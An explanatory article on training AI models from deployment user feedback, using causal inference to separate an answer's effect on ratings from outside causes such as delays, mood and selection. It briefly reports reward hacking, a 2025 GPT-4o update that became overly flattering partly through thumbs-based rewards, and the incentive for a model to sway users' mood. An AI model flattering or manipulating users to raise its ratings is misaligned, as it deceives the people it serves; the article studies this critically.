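# Training AI models on user feedback that reflects more than the model's answer

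## What users' ratings record and how they train models

Companies that run AI assistants and coding tools collect users' reactions, and several train later versions of their models on them. Deployment feedback means signals like these from users of a released product, as opposed to the judgments of annotators paid to grade answers. It costs little to collect and comes from the people the product is meant for, but a user's reaction depends on more than the model's answer.

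Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, send an assistant the same request for a function that sorts customer records by date, and receive the same correct code. Ana waits two seconds, sees the code work and clicks thumbs-up. Ben waits forty seconds because the servers are busy. Ben's program then crashes because a database password expired that morning, and Ben clicks thumbs-down. The company now has two records with the same prompt and answer, one marked good and the other bad. The wait and the expired password are outside causes, meaning things other than the answer's content that change the feedback.

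### What products collect

*Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of conversational agents, uses the standard distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, for example as a rating or a correction. Companies infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as clicks, skips or time spent on a page.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most common form of explicit feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 of them asked for feedback. These products almost always invited complaints but invited praise less often or in less detail. After the user clicks, many products show a list of possible reasons or a comment box.

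Even a deliberate click can be hard to interpret. When Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay users try a prototype, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text on the screen or to the whole feature. Some participants whose test scenario involved a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. The study is too small to establish how common these reactions are, but it shows that a thumbs-down may concern something other than the answer above it, and that some of the worst failures may not produce a thumbs-down.

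Implicit feedback covers a wider range of behaviour, including copying an answer, asking for a new one, rephrasing the question, complaining and leaving. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested thumbs, heart reactions and written comments as signals, along with whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Coding tools provide other signals. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a feature of the code editor Cursor that proposes the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company collects a great many acceptances and rejections. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor also tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase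 and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

Explicit feedback is very sparse by comparison:

- In Meta's general chatbot, about 0.1% of the model's messages receive a heart, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.
- At Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked a thumb on 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations.
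- Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones.

The rates are not exactly comparable because their denominators differ (messages, turns, sessions), but all of them are tiny. This is why companies turn to users' behaviour. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of each developer's next message and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns (around 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

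The extra feedback is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer because they are satisfied with it or because they want to complain about it. Someone who keeps chatting may be enjoying the conversation or still waiting for a usable reply. A developer may write an irritated message after a correct answer they did not understand, or a contented one after an answer with a subtle error. Nam and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and add that personality and stress also affect how people write.

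### From log to trained model

Han and colleagues describe in unusual detail how such signals are used in training. Their signal is the heart that a user can add to an answer by pressing and holding it. They classify hearts as implicit feedback, although a user who adds one is rating the answer on purpose. They label every answer in the log 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not. The zeros therefore include answers that annoyed people, answers that left them indifferent, and answers that pleased people who did not bother to react. Because hearts are rare, the researchers built a training set of one million examples in which they raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%.

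The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that learns to predict the feedback. Each training example consists of a context (up to ten turns of earlier conversation plus the user's latest message), the answer, and the label. The researchers took a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and replaced its usual output layer with one that produces a single score between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a standard loss:

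loss = −[ s · log p(x, a) + (1 − s) · log(1 − p(x, a)) ]

Here x is the context, a the answer, s the label and p(x, a) the model's prediction. The loss is large when the model is confidently wrong about whether the user gave a heart. Over many examples, the prediction approaches the share of similar answers in similar contexts that received a heart in the training set.

This reward model receives only the conversation and the answer, so it has no information about server delays or expired passwords. If Ana's and Ben's ratings were its only data, its best prediction would be one half for both. In a large log, some outside causes average out in this way. Others tend to occur with particular kinds of answer, and the reward model then cannot separate their effect on ratings from the effect of the answer itself.

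Developers use the finished score in several ways. They can test models with it before release. Han and colleagues, for example, run candidate models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compare their average scores. Developers can also use the score to select training examples through rejection sampling. In the version Nie and colleagues describe, a model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best answer enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the selected answers.

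The most direct way to use ratings is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives scores for them and learns to produce answers that score well. In Han and colleagues' set-up, the model writes four answers to each prompt and learns from the one with the highest score, while a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point. The three objectives are helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, safety, with a weight of 0.3, and the heart score, for which the researchers tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

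Developers must judge how strongly to optimise a model for such a score. Nie and colleagues decided against using their predictors of user behaviour as a reward in reinforcement learning because they judged the predictors too vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through behaviour that doesn't serve the score's purpose. They kept two of the predictors, for continuing and for thumbs-up, as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. Their main reward came from paid annotators.

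Some systems skip the reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with Continue, an open-source coding tool. If the user presses Tab, the software logs an acceptance. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the user makes some other edit, it logs a rejection. Training uses these labels directly as rewards, so a programmer who stops to answer the phone can be recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Cursor can turn live reactions into an improved version of Composer in about five hours. The company describes the objective as noisy and says it needs large batches of data to make progress.

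### How paid annotation differs

The longer-established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare answers. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, summarise it, developers train a preference model on human judgments and then use its output as the reward signal. Typically an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual statistical model for such choices, known as Bradley–Terry, is

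P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where r is the score that the reward model assigns and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Anything that raises or lowers both answers by the same amount cancels, so an annotator's bad mood does little harm if it weighs equally on both. Annotators also judge the items that the company assigns to them, whereas users decide for themselves when to react. A user normally sees a single answer, and the log offers no second answer from the same person at the same moment to set against it.

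These advantages help explain Meta's choice of main reward. Nie and colleagues could closely control the quality and composition of annotated comparisons, but found that live signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

Comparing two answers does not remove every distortion. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, points out that an answer combines content with style, and that raters may favour a longer answer without noticing. When the two answers differ in length, comparing them does not cancel out this preference. For this reason, Nie and colleagues filter their pairs for differences in length and in the number of emojis.

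Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. An annotator who only reads the code won't be affected by Ben's expired password, but will also miss a real bug that appears only when the code runs inside Ben's project. Deployment feedback is attractive mainly because it carries information about what happened after the answer, such as whether that bug appeared. But this is also a large part of the problem, because the feedback can reflect the expired password too.

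### The causal vocabulary

To separate the answer's contribution from everything else, we need a few terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would change if someone intervened. When Ben asked the question, the assistant could have given answer a or another answer, b. With the same wait and the same expired password, Ben might have rated a and b differently. These two ratings are called potential outcomes. The difference between them is the effect of the answer on Ben's rating, but the company can observe only one of the two.

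Averages over many users can sometimes stand in for the missing rating. Cho distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse, which in the case of ratings look like this:

E[ R | answer = a ]  and  E[ R | do(answer = a) ]

The expression on the left is the average rating R among cases where the system gave answer a. The one on the right is the average rating that would result if the system were forced to give a regardless of circumstances. An A/B test approximates the right-hand average because it assigns users to different versions of a product at random, which makes the groups alike on average. Ordinary logs supply only the left-hand average. Three kinds of factor determine how that average relates to the effect of the answer.

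A confounder affects both which answer the system gives and how the user rates it. For example, a user may already be angry after several failed attempts. The anger shows in the prompt, so the assistant opens with an apology, and the user, still angry, clicks thumbs-down. Across many such conversations, apologies will appear to cause bad ratings even if they have no effect or help slightly. Nie and colleagues found a related problem in their reward models, which relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest answer. Ben's slow server is not a confounder as long as the delay is unrelated to which answer the assistant gives.

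A mediator is a factor through which the answer affects the rating. For example, an encouraging reply may lift a user's mood, and the better mood may lead to a thumbs-up. A correction that removed all influence of mood would therefore remove part of the answer's own effect. That effect is not always welcome, because flattery can also raise ratings by lifting the user's mood. Frik and colleagues cite the best-known case, a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. One contributing factor was a reward based partly on thumbs ratings. Finding out how much of a rating the answer caused is therefore a separate task from deciding whether the answer served the user.

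Selection into feedback determines which answers receive any feedback, and it misleads when it depends on how satisfied the user is. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. They attribute this to satisfied users often simply ending the conversation. A company that read only the follow-up messages would hear mostly from people whose problem was still unsolved. Feedback also depends on the stage of the conversation. Nie and colleagues observed that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore tends to favour long answers over questions, even where the question made the good answer possible.

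Selection can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues examined feedback that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, and found a rise in conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They could not determine whether the assistant's behaviour had changed or whether different people had started sending feedback.

Ana and Ben received the same answer but rated it differently, so the answer caused none of the difference between their ratings. Real logs rarely contain such a pair. They contain different answers to different people in different circumstances, with at most one rating for each. The central question for any method that trains on these logs is how much of a rating the answer caused, and what a model learns when training does not separate the answer's effect from other influences.

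## When outside causes bias training and when they only add noise

A rating that partly reflects a server delay or the user's mood can still train a model in the right direction. This depends on whether the outside causes are related to the answers that the model gives. To see why, write the rating as

R = f(x, a) + u

where x is the context, a is the answer, f(x, a) is the answer's contribution to the rating in that context, and u is the combined effect of all outside causes. For Ana and Ben, f was the same, but Ben's u was much lower.

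### Why unrelated causes cancel on average

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy π(a | x), which gives each possible answer a probability in each context. Policy-gradient methods estimate how to change the model's parameters in order to raise the average rating. They rely on the identity

∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇log π(a | x) ]

in which ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the parameters. The term ∇log π(a | x) is the direction of change that makes answer a more probable. Each sampled answer moves the parameters in its own direction, in proportion to its rating.

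Putting f + u in place of R splits this gradient into a part that comes from the answers and a part that comes from outside causes. Suppose that u is independent of a given x. In other words, users in the same context face the same mix of delays, moods and mishaps whichever answer they receive. Within one context, the outside part is then

E[ u · ∇log π(a | x) | x ]
= E[u | x] · Σₐ π(a | x) ∇log π(a | x)
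= E[u | x] · ∇ Σₐ π(a | x)
= E[u | x] · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses independence to separate u from the answer. The second uses the identity π · ∇log π = ∇π. The result is zero because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives this proof for a broader class of problems, in which a learner takes a series of actions while an outside process affects its rewards.

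Suppose a model with a single parameter gives answer a with probability 0.8 and answer b with probability 0.2, and that ∇log π is 0.2 for a and −0.8 for b. If a delay takes one point off every rating, it contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.16 to the expected update through a and 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−1) = +0.16 through b. These cancel because the model gives a more often, but each rating of a changes the parameter by less. So u does not have to average zero for its effect to cancel.

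Outside causes don't have to shift every answer's rating by the same amount to avoid biasing training. A furious user, for example, might click thumbs-down on any answer, however good. As long as furious users are equally likely to receive each answer, training still raises the average rating across the current mix of users. If that mix changes, the learned preferences may no longer be right.

### Reducing the noise

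Outside causes that cancel on average still make each rating less informative. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the answer. The derivation above applies to any such quantity, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the variance. The usual choice is the average rating in context x. This removes the part of u that is predictable from x, such as the tendency of people who ask about tax to rate harshly, but it cannot remove the difference in ratings caused by Ana waiting two seconds and Ben waiting forty.

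A baseline that includes the measured outside cause can remove more of the noise. Mao and colleagues trained a program to send incoming jobs to one of two servers, with a reward for short completion times. The best policy is to pick the shorter queue, but a burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad. When the baseline also included the sequence of jobs that arrived afterwards, the variance of the gradient fell by a factor of 50 and the reward in testing rose by 33%. The program could not have used those arrivals when it chose a server, but the baseline could use them in training because they did not depend on that choice. An AI company could include recorded waiting times in its baseline in the same way if the answer had no effect on the wait.

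Reinforcement learning researchers call the outside part of a reward exogenous. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is a short commute. The car chooses the route, but the travel time depends mostly on everyone else's traffic. Formally, they split the state of the world into an exogenous part z (the traffic) and an endogenous part e (the car's position), such that

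P(e′, z′ | e, z, a) = P(z′ | z) · P(e′ | e, z, a)

The action a does not appear in the first factor, so the car's actions do not affect how the traffic develops. If the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on z and a term that depends on e, z and a, then any policy that is optimal for the second term alone is also optimal for the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, keeps this additive condition.

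Dietterich and colleagues also calculate how noise affects the number of trials needed. By Chebyshev's inequality, Var / (δε²) trials are enough to estimate a policy's average reward to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For star ratings with a variance of 1, 2,000 ratings would be enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 stars with 95% confidence. If outside causes tripled the variance, that number would rise to 6,000.

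Their remedy is to predict the reward from the exogenous variables and train on the remainder. They tested it on a simulated mobile phone network built from five days of data from 105 cells, where the reward depended heavily on how many people were using their phones. The learners with the exogenous part removed converged in 165 steps. By then the ordinary learner had achieved 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps for the rest. Removing the exogenous part does not always help. If the exogenous and endogenous parts of the reward tend to offset each other, the total can vary less than the endogenous part alone. In a test the researchers designed to have this property, the learner with the true exogenous part removed learned more slowly.

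Recorded outside causes can sometimes show what a different choice would have achieved. A shop that records each day's demand, for example, can calculate the profit any other stock order would have made. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner in this position never has to experiment and can act on what past data favour. But the result requires a known reward function, and with user ratings that function is unknown. Even a company that recorded Ben's wait and expired password would not know how he would have rated a different answer, so it would still have to try different answers on different people.

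Often nobody records the outside cause, but later events contain traces of it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who plays soccer badly with strangers and wins because a teammate turns out to be excellent. Ordinary policy gradients reinforce everything the child did. A baseline that accounted for the teammate's skill, which became apparent only during the game, would have predicted the win and left little to reinforce.

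Their method trains a network to summarise what happened after the action. The summary should help predict the reward, but a second network should be unable to infer the learner's action from it. If the summary is independent of the action given the situation, the gradient stays unbiased and the variance of the advantage estimate does not increase. Without this condition, the baseline computed from the summary can absorb the action's own effect. The learner then treats every outcome as luck and learns nothing, which the researchers compare to learned helplessness. In a simple test with random noise added to the reward, ordinary policy gradients got much worse as the noise increased, while the new method was largely unaffected. At very low noise, the new method did worse than usual because the summary still contained some information about the action.

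A user's next message poses the same difficulty. If Ben writes that the database password had expired, that is good evidence that something other than the code caused the failure, but if he writes only that the program crashed, the code may be at fault. A baseline that used the message without distinguishing these cases would subtract part of the code's own effect.

### Why real training is less forgiving

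The cancellation holds for the expected direction of an idealised update, but common training algorithms depart from this ideal. The widely used GRPO algorithm samples several answers to one prompt and weights each answer by its reward's distance from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when answers are either right or wrong, the weight on a correct answer is √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ and n⁺ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the group. One success among eight answers gets a weight of about 2.6, seven times the size of the weight on each failure. If that success was due to luck, luck has a large influence on the update.

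Many algorithms also clip their updates, which limits how far one batch of data can change an answer's probability. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that random errors in the reward shrink the expected unclipped gradient but preserve its direction, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With clipping, this does not always hold. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a case in which Qwen-Math models improved on a mathematics benchmark after training on purely random rewards. Some researchers attribute the gains to memorised test problems and others to clipping.

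Reward models add a further problem because developers fit them to a finite log. If a few unlucky users happened to receive similar answers, the reward model may score that kind of answer too low. The error then recurs whenever the chat model writes such an answer in training, so it no longer averages out. Strong optimisation also tends to find answers whose scores are too high by chance. A larger log reduces these errors, but not the bias from an outside cause that is related to the answer by more than chance.

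### A hidden cause of both answer and rating

When one assistant answers a single message, its answer depends only on the context and on random sampling, so a user's hidden mood cannot affect the answer unless it shows in the context. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, explicitly assume this independence for systems that respond once, without memory of the user. They also describe how it fails. Over several rounds, the user's state shapes the follow-up messages and through them the later answers, so the conversation as a whole depends on that state. And when people can choose between models, a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its answers more favourably. Comparing the models' average ratings would then partly compare their groups of readers.

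A company can also create a confounder by discarding information it has. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that leaving a feature out of training is harmless if the feature had no influence on what the system showed, even if it affects clicks, but causes bias if it influenced both. In their simulation, a team personalises recommendations with two features for a day and then goes back to using one. The training procedure that worked before now uses a log from the two-feature system, so the click rate falls the next day. It recovers once the log comes from the one-feature system. If two versions in an A/B test train on a shared log, the version with fewer features stays biased for as long as the test runs.

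An AI assistant could run into this problem if it gave shorter answers when its servers were busy and the busy servers also made everyone wait longer.

| Period | Short answers | Users satisfied | Long answers | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 200 | 80% | 800 | 75% |
| Peak | 800 | 60% | 200 | 55% |
| Both | 1,000 | 64% | 1,000 | 71% |

Short answers score 5 points higher in each period but 7 points lower overall, because the assistant gave most of them at peak times, when users were less satisfied with everything. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In Merkov and colleagues' example, people who drink more champagne live longer overall, but among people with the same income, those who drink more live shorter lives.

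To estimate what would happen if the assistant always gave one kind of answer, we average over the periods in their actual proportions:

P(satisfied | do(a)) = Σ_z P(satisfied | a, z) · P(z)

Here z is the period. Each period accounts for half of the conversations, so the result is 70% for short answers and 65% for long ones. A company that trained on the raw averages would switch to long answers and expect 71% satisfaction. It would actually get 65%, which is below the 67.5% it had before. (This assumes that the change does not itself slow the servers.)

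Subtracting each period's average rating (76% off-peak and 59% at peak) would not fully solve the problem. Short answers would come out ahead by 3.2 points instead of 5, because each period's average also reflects which answer length was more common in that period. If the assistant had chosen between short and long answers at random, regardless of the time, the raw averages would have been about 70% for short answers and 65% for long ones, and the busy servers would only have added noise.

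Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the same kind of adjustment for reward models. The formula requires a record of z and examples of both kinds of answer in every period. If the assistant had never given a long answer at peak times, reweighting the log could not supply the missing 55%, even with the propensity weighting that researchers often use for this purpose.

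### An answer that changes its own circumstances

Waiting time is an outside cause when it depends on how many other people are using the servers. But if longer answers take longer to write, waiting time is also partly an effect of the answer. Then u depends on a, and u's contribution to the gradient does not cancel.

Suppose a long answer's content raises satisfaction by 4 points but the extra wait lowers it by 6. Training on raw ratings favours the short answer, while training on ratings corrected for waiting time favours the long one. Both results are correct, because the raw rating measures the whole experience on current hardware and the corrected rating measures the content without the extra wait. If the company later buys faster servers, a model trained on raw ratings will have learned to be brief for a reason that no longer applies.

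The same choice arises when an answer affects the user's mood. Leaving the mood's effect in the rating also gives the model an incentive to influence the user's mood.

### When satisfaction decides who rates

Most answers receive no rating, and this can also create bias. But the better answer still ranks higher if users' likelihood of leaving a rating depends only on whether they are satisfied, not on the kind of answer they received. Suppose satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 2% of the time. If one answer satisfies 70% of users and another 60%, about 54% and 43% of their ratings will be positive. Both figures are too low, but the order is right because the odds of a positive rating are halved for every answer.

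The ranking can reverse when users also react differently to different kinds of answer, as Meta's users did with clarifying questions. Suppose a clarifying question satisfies 80% of users and a direct answer satisfies 60%. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.5% of the time after the question and 2% of the time after the direct answer, while dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 1% of the time after either. The question then gets 67% positive ratings and the direct answer 75%, and collecting more ratings wouldn't change this.

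Selection can even make an unrelated cause look related to the answer. If users leave feedback only when their overall experience was bad, a good answer gets feedback mainly when something else went wrong, such as a long wait. Better answers then tend to appear with longer waits in the feedback, though answer quality and wait time may be independent across the whole product.

### What comparing answers to the same prompt removes

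Many effects of the context do no harm in the later stages of training. Suppose a reward model scores answer a to prompt x as f(x, a) + g(x), where g(x) reflects that some topics attract unhappy users. When developers sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, g(x) doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every answer. In a policy gradient, g(x) drops out in expectation, as a baseline does.

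A topic's effect on ratings does not cancel when answers to different prompts are compared. Rejection sampling with a fixed threshold, as in Nie and colleagues' method, can keep a mediocre answer on a topic people enjoy and reject a good one on a topic that annoys them. Each answer it keeps is still the best available for its prompt, but the training set will contain more of the topics people enjoy.

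Cancellation also requires the reward model to have separated g from f correctly, which is difficult when certain answers occur almost only in certain situations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of professional topics, which usually lead to formal answers. If people asking about work are harder to please, low ratings will accompany both the topic and the tone. A reward model that has seen few informal answers about work has little evidence of how much of the effect comes from each. It may lower the score for formality itself, and this error does not cancel because it differs between a formal and an informal answer to the same prompt. The problem arises from thin overlap even though the topic is visible, and the paper's experiments confirm that it gets worse in practice as the correlation gets stronger.

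Some effects of the context change which answer is best. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a story. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt's effects rarely add the same constant to every answer's score, so a reward model cannot ignore the prompt even when it only compares answers to the same prompt.

### The assumptions behind a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which preference data reveal what people would prefer if shown any given pair of answers. They treat the prompt x and two answers, a and b, as a treatment in the medical sense, and the person's choice as the outcome. Let L(x; a, b) be 1 if the person would prefer a to b, and 0 otherwise. The data contain this choice only for the prompt and pair that the person actually saw. Three assumptions fill the gap:

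- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make about that prompt and that pair. A coding tool breaks this assumption when it logs a programmer's phone call as a rejection.
- **Unconfoundedness:** L(x; a, b) is independent of which prompt and answers the person received. The people who judge one kind of text therefore do not differ systematically from those who judge another.
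- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

Together these imply that

E[ L(x; a, b) ] = E[ L | prompt = x, answers = a, b ]

so the observed share of people who chose a equals the share who would choose it if the pair went to everyone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share determines the difference between the two answers' rewards but not their absolute level.

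Positivity can't realistically hold for actual text, since almost every prompt and answer in a log occurs only once. The researchers therefore replace it with two assumptions about latent features, which are underlying properties such as topic, correctness, tone or length. Latent sufficiency means that a text affects the reward only through these features, and latent positivity means that every combination of them can occur. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, developers can predict the reaction to a new answer from reactions to earlier texts with the same features. A longer list of features is more likely to cover everything users care about, as sufficiency requires, but it also makes some combinations rarer, so positivity is harder to satisfy. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones may be enough with data from several different settings.

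Unconfoundedness is the assumption that deployed products most plainly violate, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine an assistant used by both medical experts and untrained people. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, which lead to answers full of jargon, and to like detailed, technical answers. Expertise thus affects both the answer a person sees and the rating they give it. A reward model trained on these data may learn that jargon pleases people in general, when it mostly pleases the experts whose questions prompt it.

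How much this matters depends on what the company wants. If it only wants to satisfy the people who actually send a given prompt, their ratings of different answers to that prompt are the right evidence, and the gradient result from the start of this section applies. The problem arises when a reward model applies a preference learned from one group's prompts to another group's. For example, a patient who pastes in a specialist's letter and asks what it means has written a prompt that looks like an expert's, and may get an answer that only an expert would want.

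If the company knew which users were experts, it could require the assumptions to hold within each group. Unconfoundedness would then be more plausible, but the company would also need some experts who ask simple questions and some untrained users who ask technical ones. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would break the link between expertise and prompt, but the two groups would still prefer different answers, so an average over both could suit one of them badly.

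### When the task outcome is an outside cause

Ben's program crashed, and the crash lowered the rating. Whether to count the crash as an outside cause depends on why it happened. Cho writes each variable in a causal model as a function of its causes plus external noise. Applied to Ben, this gives

outcome = h(code, ε)

where ε stands for everything else that affects whether the program runs, including the password. The outcome itself is a mediator, since the code can affect the rating through it. Only ε is an outside cause. The practical test is to hold ε fixed and ask whether a different answer would have changed the result. With an expired password, every version of the sorting function would have failed. With a bug in the function, a correct version would have worked, and the crash is exactly what the company needs to know about.

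Some cases fall in between. Different code might have reported a failed login instead of crashing, which would have saved Ben an hour. And if Ben's prompt had included an earlier login error, a good assistant could have pointed it out, so failing to mention the expired password would have been a fault in the answer.

When a company has a large log of user ratings, it is usually better to leave the effect of task outcomes in the ratings and correct only for causes that the answer could not have affected, such as a server failure that the company recorded separately. Some good code will be penalised for bad luck, but this averages out if the luck is unrelated to the answer. Subtracting the outcome to make the ratings fairer would also remove the evidence of real bugs, and collecting more data would not recover it.

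This advice fails when outside causes are correlated with particular answers. Jin and Syrgkanis note that the difficulty of a code repository can affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether its patch succeeds. If developers save the strongest assistant for the hardest repositories, its patches may fail more often than a weaker assistant's. The success rates alone would not reveal this because, as Cho points out, different causal processes can produce the same statistical relationship when some variables are missing from the data. The company would have to run both assistants on the same repositories, just as it could rerun Ben's code with a valid password.

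## Laboratory experiments on waiting time, expectations, mood and outcomes

Ben's slow server and expired password lowered his rating, but we can't tell from a log by how much. In real use, slow answers also tend to be long answers to difficult questions, so comparing the ratings of fast and slow answers reveals little about the effect of the wait itself. An experimenter can isolate that effect by choosing at random who waits. The same method works for expectations, outcomes and moods, but for AI answers there is less evidence on these than on waiting time.

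### Waiting for written answers

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States an assistant built on GPT-4o and randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. After that, the text always appeared at the same pace. Some participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. Everyone completed three tasks and then rated the assistant's answers as a whole on seven scales from 1 to 7.

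The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.037, meaning that the delay accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings not explained by the other factors in the design. The average rating for usefulness was 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, with an effect size of 0.032. The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from either, although the paper's abstract describes the 2-second answers as less useful than both. The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including trust. The type of task had a much larger effect on usefulness than the delay did, with an effect size of 0.13.

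When researchers test seven ratings, one may differ by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.007 for each rating. The p-value for thoughtfulness (0.007) is right at that limit, and the p-value for usefulness (0.028) is above it.

In this experiment, longer waits changed some explicit judgments but had no detectable effect on the logged actions that a company might use as implicit feedback. People sent about as many prompts after long waits as after short ones, and they copied and pasted about as often.

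Participants' comments suggest a reason for the higher ratings. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its influence, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% suspected a technical problem. But participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not all judge the same answers. Twelve people reported changing how they prompted because of the wait, for example by putting more information into one request. Fuller prompts may have produced better answers, which would explain part of the higher ratings.

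The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than assigned. This rule allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second condition but 4 seconds in the 20-second condition, so it probably removed people mainly from the 2-second condition. If those people differed from the rest, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

Fixing the text in advance keeps the answers from differing. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people ten AI-written continuations of stories and business texts. They randomly paired the texts with five ways of appearing on the screen: at about 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, backwards, or in random order. Participants rated the text highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, and lowest when it appeared backwards or in random order, although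 the researchers had predicted no difference in judged quality because the pairing was random.

The effect on judged quality was small (0.02), and part of it came from the two odd displays. The effect on reading comfort was much larger (0.19). Some participants nevertheless let the pace affect how they judged the content. One wrote that the faster versions often lacked depth, although any text could appear at any speed.

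People also draw conclusions from speed when they do not wait themselves. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, told participants that a colleague or an algorithm had produced a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause". Participants judged slow human predictions to be more accurate than fast ones, but slow algorithmic predictions to be slightly less accurate. They inferred more effort from a slow response in both cases, but most thought that prediction was easy for an algorithm, and extra effort did not improve their opinion of its work.

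When the researchers described a prediction as very difficult because little information was available, participants trusted slow predictions more. This may help explain why the result differs from that of Tan and colleagues, since users may think writing or career advice is harder for a machine than forecasting sales.

Repeated use can strengthen the effect of speed on ratings. In one of the studies, 236 people rated twelve football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. On a scale of 1 to 7, the fast predictions averaged 4.68 and the slow ones 4.06. The gap grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last, so an experiment with a single rating could underestimate the effect on regular users.

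### Waiting in a spoken conversation

Delays had a more clearly negative effect in a voice study, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025). In it, 54 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine virtual characters, such as a hotel receptionist, who replied 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds after the person finished speaking. Every participant experienced all three delays, and the researchers varied which character had which delay.

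Longer delays lowered ratings of the characters' competence (effect size 0.065) and of the overall impression they made (0.127). At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, compared with about 18 expected by chance.

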